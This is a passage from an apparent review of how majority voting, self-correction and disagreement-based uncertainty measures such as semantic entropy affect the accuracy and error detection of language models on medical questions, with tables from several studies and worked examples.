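When models were given only the question, voting corrected between one and two answers per model out of 200 and removed about one high-risk error for every two models. Eryılmaz and colleagues, who studied disagreement between samples as a warning sign, measured an even smaller accuracy gain of 0.15 points.

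Voting added only 0.2 points of the 0.7-point difference between 79.3% and 80.0%. Wind and colleagues also recorded how often individual samples were right, and the average was 79.8%, so the other 0.5 points were already present when the models answered once at the higher temperature.

The experiment's design probably limited the gain from voting. Wind and colleagues told every model to reply with only the letter of an option, and they allowed ordinary models no more than ten tokens. Only the reasoning models could work through a question before answering. For the others, the vote was over repeated picks of a letter, without the varied lines of reasoning that self-consistency was meant to exploit. The experiment is good evidence about a form of voting that takes little compute and that a hospital might well use, but weaker evidence about voting over full chains of thought.

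### What better evidence did for the same questions

In a wider test, Wind and colleagues gave the 200 questions to 34 models and varied the material in the prompt. The models' main answers came from single responses, without voting.

| Contents of the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% |
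| Retrieved reference articles | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| Clinician-written evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% |

Clinician-written evidence improved all 34 models and cut high-risk errors by more than three quarters. No hospital could expect this result, because the radiologist who wrote the evidence knew the correct answers. For example, the correct answer to a question about blocked leg arteries was that patients should take two anti-clotting drugs after receiving a stent. As evidence, the radiologist wrote a sentence explaining that the two drugs lower the risk of a clot after stenting and that guidelines recommend them, so a model only had to match the sentence to the option. Wind and colleagues therefore treat 94.1% as the most that perfectly chosen evidence could achieve.

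The retrieved articles are the fairer comparison because a program found them on the radiology reference site Radiopaedia without access to the answers. They raised accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered high-risk errors by 2.4 points. Both changes are modest but several times larger than those from voting, although the two experiments used different numbers of models.

The multi-step search results show why harm needs to be measured separately from accuracy. In that condition, a program broke the question into parts, searched for each and wrote a report for the model to read. Accuracy was two points higher than with plain retrieval, but high-risk errors were also slightly more common.

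### Voting across different models

If samples from one model share its weaknesses, one remedy is to let different models vote. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models and took the majority answer in each group. The results below are for models given only the question.

| Group of three | Accuracy, best member | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, safest member | High-risk errors, vote | All three chose the same wrong option |
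|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models from three developers | 86.9% | 86.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Large models from three developers | 88.4% | 85.5% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen | 79.9% | 80.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Small, medium and large models from three developers | 82.9% | 80.0% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

No group was clearly more accurate than its best member, and two were clearly less accurate. In the group of large models, DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.4%, but the other two outvoted it often enough to lower the group's accuracy to 85.5% and raise the rate of high-risk errors by two points. Voting is still somewhat useful to a hospital that does not know which model is best for its patients, since the group was more accurate than two of its three members.

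The last column is more worrying. The three large models had individual error rates of about 20%, 17% and 12%. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong together on about 0.4% of the questions. They agreed on the same wrong option on 7% of the questions (14) when given only the question, and on 9% with retrieved articles in the prompt. Without the articles, these unanimous errors made up about half of the group's errors. Separately built models can fail in the same way, so a doctor who used all three to check one another would have had no sign of trouble in those cases.

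### Questions without answer options

Voting on free-text answers has had mixed results. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a vote over five samples from a small reasoning model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used 500 test questions from each of three collections. CareQA consists of open-ended clinical questions. For PubMedQA, the model had to give a reasoned answer based on the research. For CECMed, it had to judge the severity of an elderly patient's illness from a summary of their admission and history. A second small language model scored the answers.

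| Collection | One answer | Vote over five | Five graded examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA | 0.229 | 0.206 | 0.246 |
| PubMedQA | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.730 |
| CECMed | 0.390 | 0.414 | 0.738 |

Voting helped on PubMedQA and hurt on CareQA by the same amount, equivalent to about 12 questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of possible answers. PubMedQA allows few conclusions, so a vote can filter out an outlier, whereas answers to an open-ended question can go wrong in many ways. On CECMed, voting produced a gain of 2.4 points, although they describe it as having failed there. But it also increased the share of fabricated or unsupported statements, from 18.9% to 20.3%.

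The model's low accuracy on CareQA before voting probably matters as well. It was right less than a quarter of the time, so on many questions the correct answer was probably not the one it gave most often. The same problem may help explain why voting lowered accuracy in the intensive care study by Tamo and colleagues.

Voting lowered Flan-PaLM's score on PubMedQA but raised this model's. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring methods, so a hospital cannot tell from the type of question alone whether voting will work.

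The last column shows results for a method that adds good and bad examples of reasoning to the prompt, each with a quality score. It beat voting on all three collections and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on CECMed. Part of the advantage came from a model with more than four times as many parameters, which wrote the examples. Even so, as in Wind and colleagues' study, changing the model's input helped more than asking it again.

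### Asking the model to check its own answer

Self-correction also uses extra computation, but the user shows the model its own answer and reasoning and asks for a review instead of drawing independent samples. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both now old. The prompt told the model to act as a critical reviewer and look for factual and logical errors. If the model found none, the process stopped. Otherwise, it revised its reasoning and answer and reviewed them again, for up to ten rounds.

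On MedQA, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% for GPT-4o and from 74.8% to 76.0% for GPT-4o-mini. On PubMedQA, it fell from 70.8% to 69.0% for GPT-4o and from 71.6% to 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini. On 244 questions from Spanish specialist exams, GPT-4o got two fewer right and GPT-4o-mini's score did not change. More rounds did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4o approved its first answer in more than 85% of cases on every set of questions, including many of its wrong answers on PubMedQA, where it got nearly three in ten questions wrong.

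A cruder version of the technique did no better. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* reports the effect of asking "Are you sure?" after each of 376 answers. ChatGPT changed 22 answers, DeepSeek 15, Grok 30 and Qwen 25. The changes left DeepSeek with one more correct answer, Qwen with one fewer, and ChatGPT and Grok with two fewer each.

In recent tests, self-correction changed accuracy about as little as voting did, but the two methods fail differently. Voting works only if the correct answer is the model's most common one, while self-correction requires the model to detect its mistake using the same knowledge that led to it. A single bad review can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas a single bad sample seldom changes a vote.

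### Why the gains shrank

The effect of voting on a set of questions has a simple formula. For question *q*, let *p*<sub>q</sub> be the chance that a single sample is right, and let *m*<sub>q</sub> be 1 if the model's most probable answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With *Q* questions and very many samples for each, the gain over a single random sample is

gain = (1/*Q*) Σ (*m*<sub>q</sub> − *p*<sub>q</sub>), with *q* running from 1 to *Q*

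If the model gives the right answer to a question in 70% of samples, voting raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.3. If it gives the right answer in 30% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 70%, voting lowers that number by 0.3. If it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, voting changes nothing.

Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct, but this explains only part of the drop in accuracy gains. Flan-PaLM got 39.7% of MedQA questions wrong without voting, and voting removed 18% of those errors. In the test by Wind and colleagues, the models got 20.7% of the questions wrong, and voting removed about 3% of those errors. If voting had removed 18% there too, accuracy would have risen by nearly four percentage points instead of 0.7.

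The rest of the change probably has more to do with variety among the samples. The formula implies that voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most the average share of samples that disagree with the most common answer. If 97% of samples agree on average, the effect is at most three points, and gains on some questions will cancel losses on others. The models in the voting experiment were close to this. Wind and colleagues measured consistency with a score based on answer entropy, which reaches 100% when every sample gives the same answer, and the average was 96.7% with the question alone. Letter-only answers may have contributed to this consistency, as may the training of reasoning models, which can compare several diagnoses within one chain of thought and so do some of what once required several samples.

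The tests have also changed from arithmetic to medical questions. Wrong answers scatter in arithmetic, but on multiple-choice medical exams they can cluster on one of the few options. When answers are free text, different wordings of the correct diagnosis can split its votes.

Voting cannot correct most of the harmful errors that remain, because nearly all the samples agree on the wrong answer. After the vote, 9.1% of answers in the question-only test were high-risk errors, and in about three quarters of these the samples were nearly unanimous. For a question with four options and 20 samples, Wind and colleagues' threshold for near-unanimity requires at least 19 samples to agree. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In the test of 34 models, 15 of the 200 questions produced almost half of all the high-risk errors, and every model was wrong on the same two of them.

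## Why voting confirms repeated errors

In the chest-pain case, one model named a heart attack in nine samples out of ten and the correct diagnosis, aortic dissection, in the tenth. If those are the model's true odds, a hospital that draws a single sample has a 10% chance of getting the right answer, but one that takes a majority vote over eleven samples has a chance of only about 0.03%. At least one of the eleven samples will name dissection about 69% of the time, but the vote will almost always discard that answer, as it would a stray error.

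A correct answer can win the vote with fewer than half of the samples if the wrong answers differ from one another, so the harm from voting depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

### The collision index

Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random from those for one question, give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

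*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose a hospital draws eight samples for the man with chest pain. Two give the correct diagnosis, dissection, while four give a heart attack and two give a pulmonary embolism. Heart attack wins the vote, and the index for the six wrong samples is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. If the six wrong samples had given six different diseases, the index would be 0 and dissection would have won with only two votes. If all six had given a heart attack, the index would be 1.

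### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size, training data and much else, so it is hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing them. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3, which can switch its reasoning mode on or off without changing its parameters. The model generated about 6,300 tokens per question with reasoning on, compared with 1,400 with it off.

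Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects with ten options per question. Althoubi also tested four other models without such a switch on the same benchmarks. The study collected eight samples per question, for a total of 74,944, half of them from Qwen3.

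The collision index rose in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Errors made with reasoning may be more alike partly because reasoning lets a model solve the easier questions, leaving errors on harder ones, where mistakes may be more alike anyway. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the index rose in all nine by nearly as much as before. Several of these differences could individually be due to chance, so the evidence rests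 on the index having risen in all nine.

With reasoning, the model made fewer errors, though those that remained were harder to outvote. Voting mainly risks choosing a wrong answer on questions where fewer than half the samples are right, and the drop in errors cut the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%.

These two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Across all eight set-ups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors in single samples, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for non-reasoning models, so overall voting was no less useful for models that reasoned. The offset may be weaker in medicine, however. The share of questions at risk shrank by a factor of 3.4 to 6.5 in mathematics, but only 1.4 to 1.6 on the two multiple-choice sets, which are closer in form to medical exams.

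### Weighting the votes by confidence

Weighting votes by confidence could correct a wrong majority if the samples with the right answer are more confident. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. Five of the 280 combinations appeared better at the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

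Taubenfeld and colleagues had more success by having each model judge its own answers, though much of the gain came from needing fewer samples. No weighting can help when every sample gives the same wrong answer. Even when the answers differ, the model's confidence in each may not show which is right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna looked at samples from a small Qwen model whose answers differed from the most common one. In these samples, the model typically gave its chosen option odds of more than 700 million to one over the next, and it was about as confident as in the samples that gave the majority answer.

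Turning on reasoning can reverse what a confidence score indicates. In the smaller Qwen3 model, Althoubi found that a high probability for the final answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. The larger model showed no such reversal.

### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna also measured how often voting does harm. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times. A 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

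Voting can slightly raise average accuracy while making the model worse on many questions, because the losses on individual questions are usually smaller than the gains. If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of samples, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points. If it answers correctly in 40% of samples and no wrong option is as common, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see the small improvement and miss the many questions that got worse.

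These models were weak. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its most common answers were bound to be wrong. Stronger models get the most common answer wrong on fewer questions, but the errors they still make can be very stable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and school science questions. They counted an error as repeated only if the model's answer at temperature 0 and fifteen further samples all meant the same wrong thing. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but not fewer repeated ones, and warning scores based on disagreement between samples could not detect the repeated errors.

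*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same pattern in stronger models taking the American law school admission test. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.4% on an official test, both with a single sample and with a vote over five samples. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of its answers. When a leading model was wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

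### Agreement caused by the order of the options

Samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of a question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this by shuffling the answer options of 48 GPQA Diamond questions and drawing 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's majority vote was right on 50% of the questions in their original order and on 29% after shuffling. For the larger GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, the size of these drops is uncertain. But both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, while an even spread would be 25%. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 35% of the questions.

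High agreement partly reflected an option's position in the list, a bias that Medprompt counters by shuffling the options. In the main part of Ding's study, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer for about three quarters of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were marked wrong. Some of these may have been mistakes in the answer key.

The studies disagree on whether different models repeat the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model made a repeated error. Ding found much more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as chance would predict. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, which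 can go wrong in many ways, while Ding used GPQA, which has only a few wrong options per question, written to be tempting. Medical exams also have tempting options, which may help explain the unanimous errors in the three-model groups of Wind and colleagues.

### How often medical samples agree on a wrong answer

The experiments by Althoubi, Bahuguna, Tan and colleagues, and Ding used mathematics, science and general questions, so they do not give error rates for medicine. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured repeated errors on medical questions. They drew eight samples per question from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and counted how often all eight agreed.

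| Question set | All eight samples agreed | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| Medical questions in MMLU-Pro | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, written at expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. A medical reasoning model of the same size did better, with 6.2% of its unanimous answers wrong, and today's leading models would presumably do better still. On the expert-level questions, about four in five of this model's unanimous answers were wrong. That result is the most worrying, because doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on hard cases.

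The researchers then tried to get the model to change its unanimous MedQA answers. A prompt telling it to re-examine its answer overturned none of them. When they added retrieved documents that might contradict the answer, the model abandoned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Because right answers were far more common, this amounted to 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. A hospital that accepted every change would therefore have lost more right answers than it could have gained.

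### Medical causes of repeated errors

In medicine, one likely source of repeated errors is guidance that was correct when the training texts were written but has since changed. Years of articles and web pages may repeat the old recommendation, while only a few recent documents contain the new one. Tan and colleagues did not test what causes repeated errors.

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026), an Australian general practitioner, tested 28 models on current Australian clinical rules. One question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. When Epstein added the text of the current recommendation to the prompt, all 28 answered correctly. Each model answered only once per prompt, so the error was repeated across models, not across samples from one model. But a vote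 among the 28 would have returned the outdated rule, and a vote over more samples from each model would probably have done the same.

Epstein could trace the origin of 153 wrong answers from an early round of ten models. About two thirds came from superseded Australian rules, and 22% came from rules in other countries. The origin of another 418 is unknown, so these shares are only a rough guide. Epstein's own answer key was also out of date on a question about preventing repeat attacks of rheumatic fever. It relied on a 2017 review, although the guideline had changed in 2020, so 19 models were at first marked wrong for giving the current answer. Some apparent repeated errors may therefore be errors in the test.

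A model given the current guideline does not always apply it fully. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but applied it in full in only 77.9%. Many incomplete answers were still clinically acceptable, and 91.6% of the model's answers were correct overall. Failures included leaving out a condition on who should receive a treatment and keeping part of the old advice. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), outdated knowledge in cancer care can lead a model to assign the wrong stage to a tumour or recommend a superseded treatment. The accompanying explanation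 may cite evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

A false premise in the question can mislead every sample at once. For example, antibiotics do not act on viruses, but a patient with influenza may ask which antibiotic will clear the virus fastest. A model that accepts the premise may name a drug in all ten samples, and the vote will then select the most common answer. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examines real patient questions of this type, in which physicians had to correct a false or unsafe assumption before they could help. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false assumptions in questions about health, science and general knowledge, only slightly better than models without reasoning. The study did not measure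 whether a model accepts the same premise in every sample, but every sample starts from the same misleading question.

Missing patient details should have a similar effect, although direct evidence on repeated samples is lacking. If the nurse had measured the man's blood pressure in only one arm, no sample could have used the difference between his arms, and a heart attack would have looked more likely in all of them. Drawing more samples would not supply the second reading. Wang, Wang and Yang mention an alternative, MediQ, which asks follow-up questions when it has too little information to answer.

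## Disagreement between samples as a warning

A majority vote over ten samples returns one diagnosis and discards the number of samples that agreed on it. But a diagnosis that appears in all ten samples is more likely to be right, on average, than one that appears in five. A hospital can therefore record how much the samples disagree and treat wide disagreement as a reason to abstain, which means withholding the answer or passing the case to a person.

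In an early test of this approach, Singhal and colleagues drew 41 samples from Flan-PaLM for each MedQA question and withheld the answer when too few samples agreed. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with 67.6% when the model answered everything by an 11-sample vote. For every 100 questions, withholding would cut the number of wrong answers from about 32 to about ten, but it would also hold back about 22 right answers.

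### Answer entropy

Answer entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread. If *p*ₐ is the share of samples that give answer *a*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σₐ *p*ₐ ln *p*ₐ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 among three diagnoses, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats. If all ten samples agree, the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten different answers give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

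Unlike agreement, entropy also depends on how the minority votes divide. In the chest-pain case, one model gave aortic dissection seven times and three other diagnoses once each. Its agreement is 70%, the same as for the 7–2–1 split, but its entropy is higher, at 0.94 nats. The other model gave heart attack nine times and dissection once, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. A filter that referred every case above 0.5 nats to a doctor would refer the correct diagnosis of dissection and let the dangerous diagnosis of heart attack through unchecked.

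### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers need grouping before anyone can count them. Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy for this purpose in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They group answers by entailment, where one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

1. The model writes ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
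2. A language model compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group and judges whether each entails the other.
3. If the entailment holds in both directions, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. A program computes the entropy over the groups.

If three samples name a heart attack in three different wordings, entropy based on the wording is 1.10 nats, while semantic entropy is 0. The full version weights each group of answers with the same meaning by the total probability the model assigned to them. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group. It performed about as well and works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

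The largest group of samples also wins a majority vote, so a single batch can supply both an answer and a warning. Bad grouping distorts both. In one example, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others simply to 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method formed two groups and raised a false alarm. It would separate "heart failure" from "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction" for the same reason.

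### Ranking errors and estimating probabilities

Researchers usually judge a warning score by its AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with entropies of 0.80 and 0, and three right answers, with entropies of 0, 0 and 0.33. These form six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The first wrong answer has higher entropy than all three right ones, so those pairs count as 3. The second ties with two right answers, which count half each, and has lower entropy than the third, which counts as 0. The AUROC is (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

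Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and free-response tasks, including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

A score can rank right answers above wrong ones and still misstate the chance that an answer is right. If a model's right answers all had 99% agreement and its wrong answers all had 95%, the AUROC would be 1, but a doctor who read "95% agreement" as a 95% chance of being right would be trusting answers that were all wrong. A score is calibrated if answers with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.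 The squared difference is 0.81 for the heart attack diagnosis, which was wrong at 90% agreement, and 0.09 for the dissection diagnosis, which was right at 70%.

### Medical comparisons

In an early medical comparison, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested agreement among samples against two signals that take less computation, the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer and the confidence the model stated when asked. On open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, agreement usually separated right answers from wrong ones best. For GPT-4, its AUROC was 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment, where several options may be partly right. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

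That study used models that are now old and included no reasoning models. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the comparison to ten open models, two of them reasoning models, and 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. They drew ten samples per question and shuffled the options each time. Semantic entropy was again the strongest signal overall, and it worked well even in small models. Reasoning models did not consistently give better warnings than ordinary ones. How well the warnings worked also varied with specialty and type of question, so a filter that a hospital has tested on cardiology cases may not work in paediatrics.

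Signals that take less computation than repeated sampling may suffice for some exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports AUROCs of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o on licensing-exam questions using only token probabilities. But the choice of tokens seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over whole responses from Qwen3, the AUROC on MedQA was 0.40, worse than guessing. Newer models' self-reported confidence is still unreliable. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration.

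In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,644 questions from a private bank of British specialist exam questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, rewritten for short free-text answers. GPT-4o was right about half the time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on the token probabilities of one answer. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 left accuracy unchanged but cut semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.71. A hospital that lowers the temperature to make its system's answers look more consistent therefore makes semantic entropy less useful as a warning of errors.

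When three specialists judged 105 of the questions themselves, the AUROC rose to 0.97. They marked 90% of answers right when all ten samples fell into one group and 11% when there were two groups. These figures deserve some caution, because the specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of the questions. Also, when there is only one group, choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity should give the same result as choosing the largest group, yet the specialists marked 57% right under one rule and 90% under the other. They may have judged a single answer in one case and the whole group in the other.

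### Prompting, voting and disagreement in one experiment

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested whether more deliberate prompting prevents errors and whether disagreement detects them. They publicly registered their plan before the experiment, which limits the scope for choosing favourable analyses afterwards. They tested every combination of 12 prompting techniques, five datasets and seven open-weight models (models that a hospital can download and run on its own computers), with ten random seeds for each combination.

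The techniques included direct answers, step-by-step reasoning, and prompts that made the model verify its work over several passes. Across the four main models, the researchers compared a technique with the baseline 176 times. The technique was significantly better in 52 comparisons, significantly worse in 54, and not clearly different in the other 70. Single-pass reasoning raised scores by 1.3 percentage points on average, while multi-pass verification lowered them by 1.5 points. The best technique added only 2.9 points.

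The researchers then drew ten direct answers to each question. Voting over them changed accuracy by 0.15 points. The entropy of those answers was more useful, though its usefulness varied. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy rose when the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about.

| Dataset | Questions scored | AUROC (95% interval) | Gain from answering half |
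|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth, questions about long patient records | 1,559 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 1,040 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 1,990 | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, where emergency patients go next | 1,930 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from withholding questions at random. On free-text answers, grouping by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.692, barely above the 0.686 from grouping by fixed rules, even though entailment takes more computation.

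Entropy was a poor warning of errors in the emergency decisions because the models repeated their wrong answers almost as consistently as their right ones. The samples agreed with one another at a rate of 0.83 when the answer was right and 0.79 when it was wrong, compared with 0.94 and 0.77 on LongHealth. Where an emergency patient goes next may also depend on things missing from the record, such as free beds or how the patient looked, and every sample would lack this information. The warning was weakest on this task, which is the closest of the four to a decision that a busy department might want to automate.

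### What a filter means for a clinic

A hypothetical clinic puts 1,000 questions to a model that is right 80% of the time, and sends a doctor the 500 answers the model is least confident in. If accuracy on the other 500 is 10.2 points higher than on the full set, as on LongHealth, 49 of them are wrong. If it is 4.3 points higher, as on the emergency decisions, about 79 are wrong. Sending the doctor a random 500 would leave 100 wrong answers unreviewed.

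As in the earlier example, suppose the doctor corrects half of the wrong answers she sees and overturns one in ten of the right ones.

| Cases sent to the doctor | Unreviewed errors | Errors sent to her | Total errors after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 180 |
| A random 500 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| The least confident 500, with the LongHealth gain | 49 | 151 | 159 |
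| The least confident 500, with the emergency gain | 79 | 121 | 177 |

With the larger gain, reviewing half the cases leaves fewer errors than reviewing all of them, because the doctor focuses on the cases where errors are concentrated and has fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. With the smaller gain, reviewing half the cases leaves about as many errors as reviewing all of them, for half the work. Both results depend on the doctor's assumed skill and the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time cannot gain ten percentage points, and a doctor reviewing half of its answers would read 500 cases to find at most 50 errors.

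In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked two models 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each. They withheld answers when the semantic entropy exceeded 0.3 in base-10 logarithms (about 0.69 nats).

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions withheld | 372 | 207 |
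| Accuracy on the rest | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Errors before filtering | 341 | 319 |
| Errors left after filtering | 79 | 158 |
| Right answers withheld | 110 | 46 |

The paper reports a filtered accuracy of 63.8% for GPT-4.1, but its results for the two image collections combine to 68.3%, which matches the 13.5-point gain it reports. The same threshold left twice as many errors with the newer model, whose answers varied less, so each model needs its own threshold.

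Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from skipping the difficult kinds of question. The filter kept 114 of 125 questions about what type of scan an image was, but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal in it. If accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised overall accuracy from 51.7% to about 69%. On the abnormality questions, which are closest to diagnosis, GPT-4o got four of its remaining 11 right. GPT-4.1 got three of its remaining 31 right, a slightly lower rate than before filtering. A filter like this may raise a system's average accuracy but help little with the questions radiologists would most like to delegate.

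The filter cost about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, including $0.61 for checking the answers against one another. The filter took about six seconds with all the calls running in parallel.

### Why unanimity is no certificate

The strictest entropy filter accepts an answer only when all the samples agree. For Qwen3 on MedQA, it would send 41% of the questions to a person and still let through the 100 unanimous errors that Wang and colleagues counted. Every unanimous answer has an entropy of 0, so a clinic could not tighten the filter further. For the same reason, the AUROC of answer entropy is 0.5 within the unanimous group, compared with 0.681 over all the MedQA questions.

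Samples sometimes all agree by chance. A model with a 90% chance of naming a heart attack in each sample will name it in all ten about 35% of the time. More samples would reveal the minority answer in many such cases, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Wind and colleagues counted high-risk answers and found that some of these repeated errors are dangerous.

Common misconceptions are especially hard to detect from disagreement between samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular false beliefs. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same questions. This suggests that a model's internal state can contain signs of error that are missing from its sampled answers,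 although hospitals cannot inspect that state in most commercial models.

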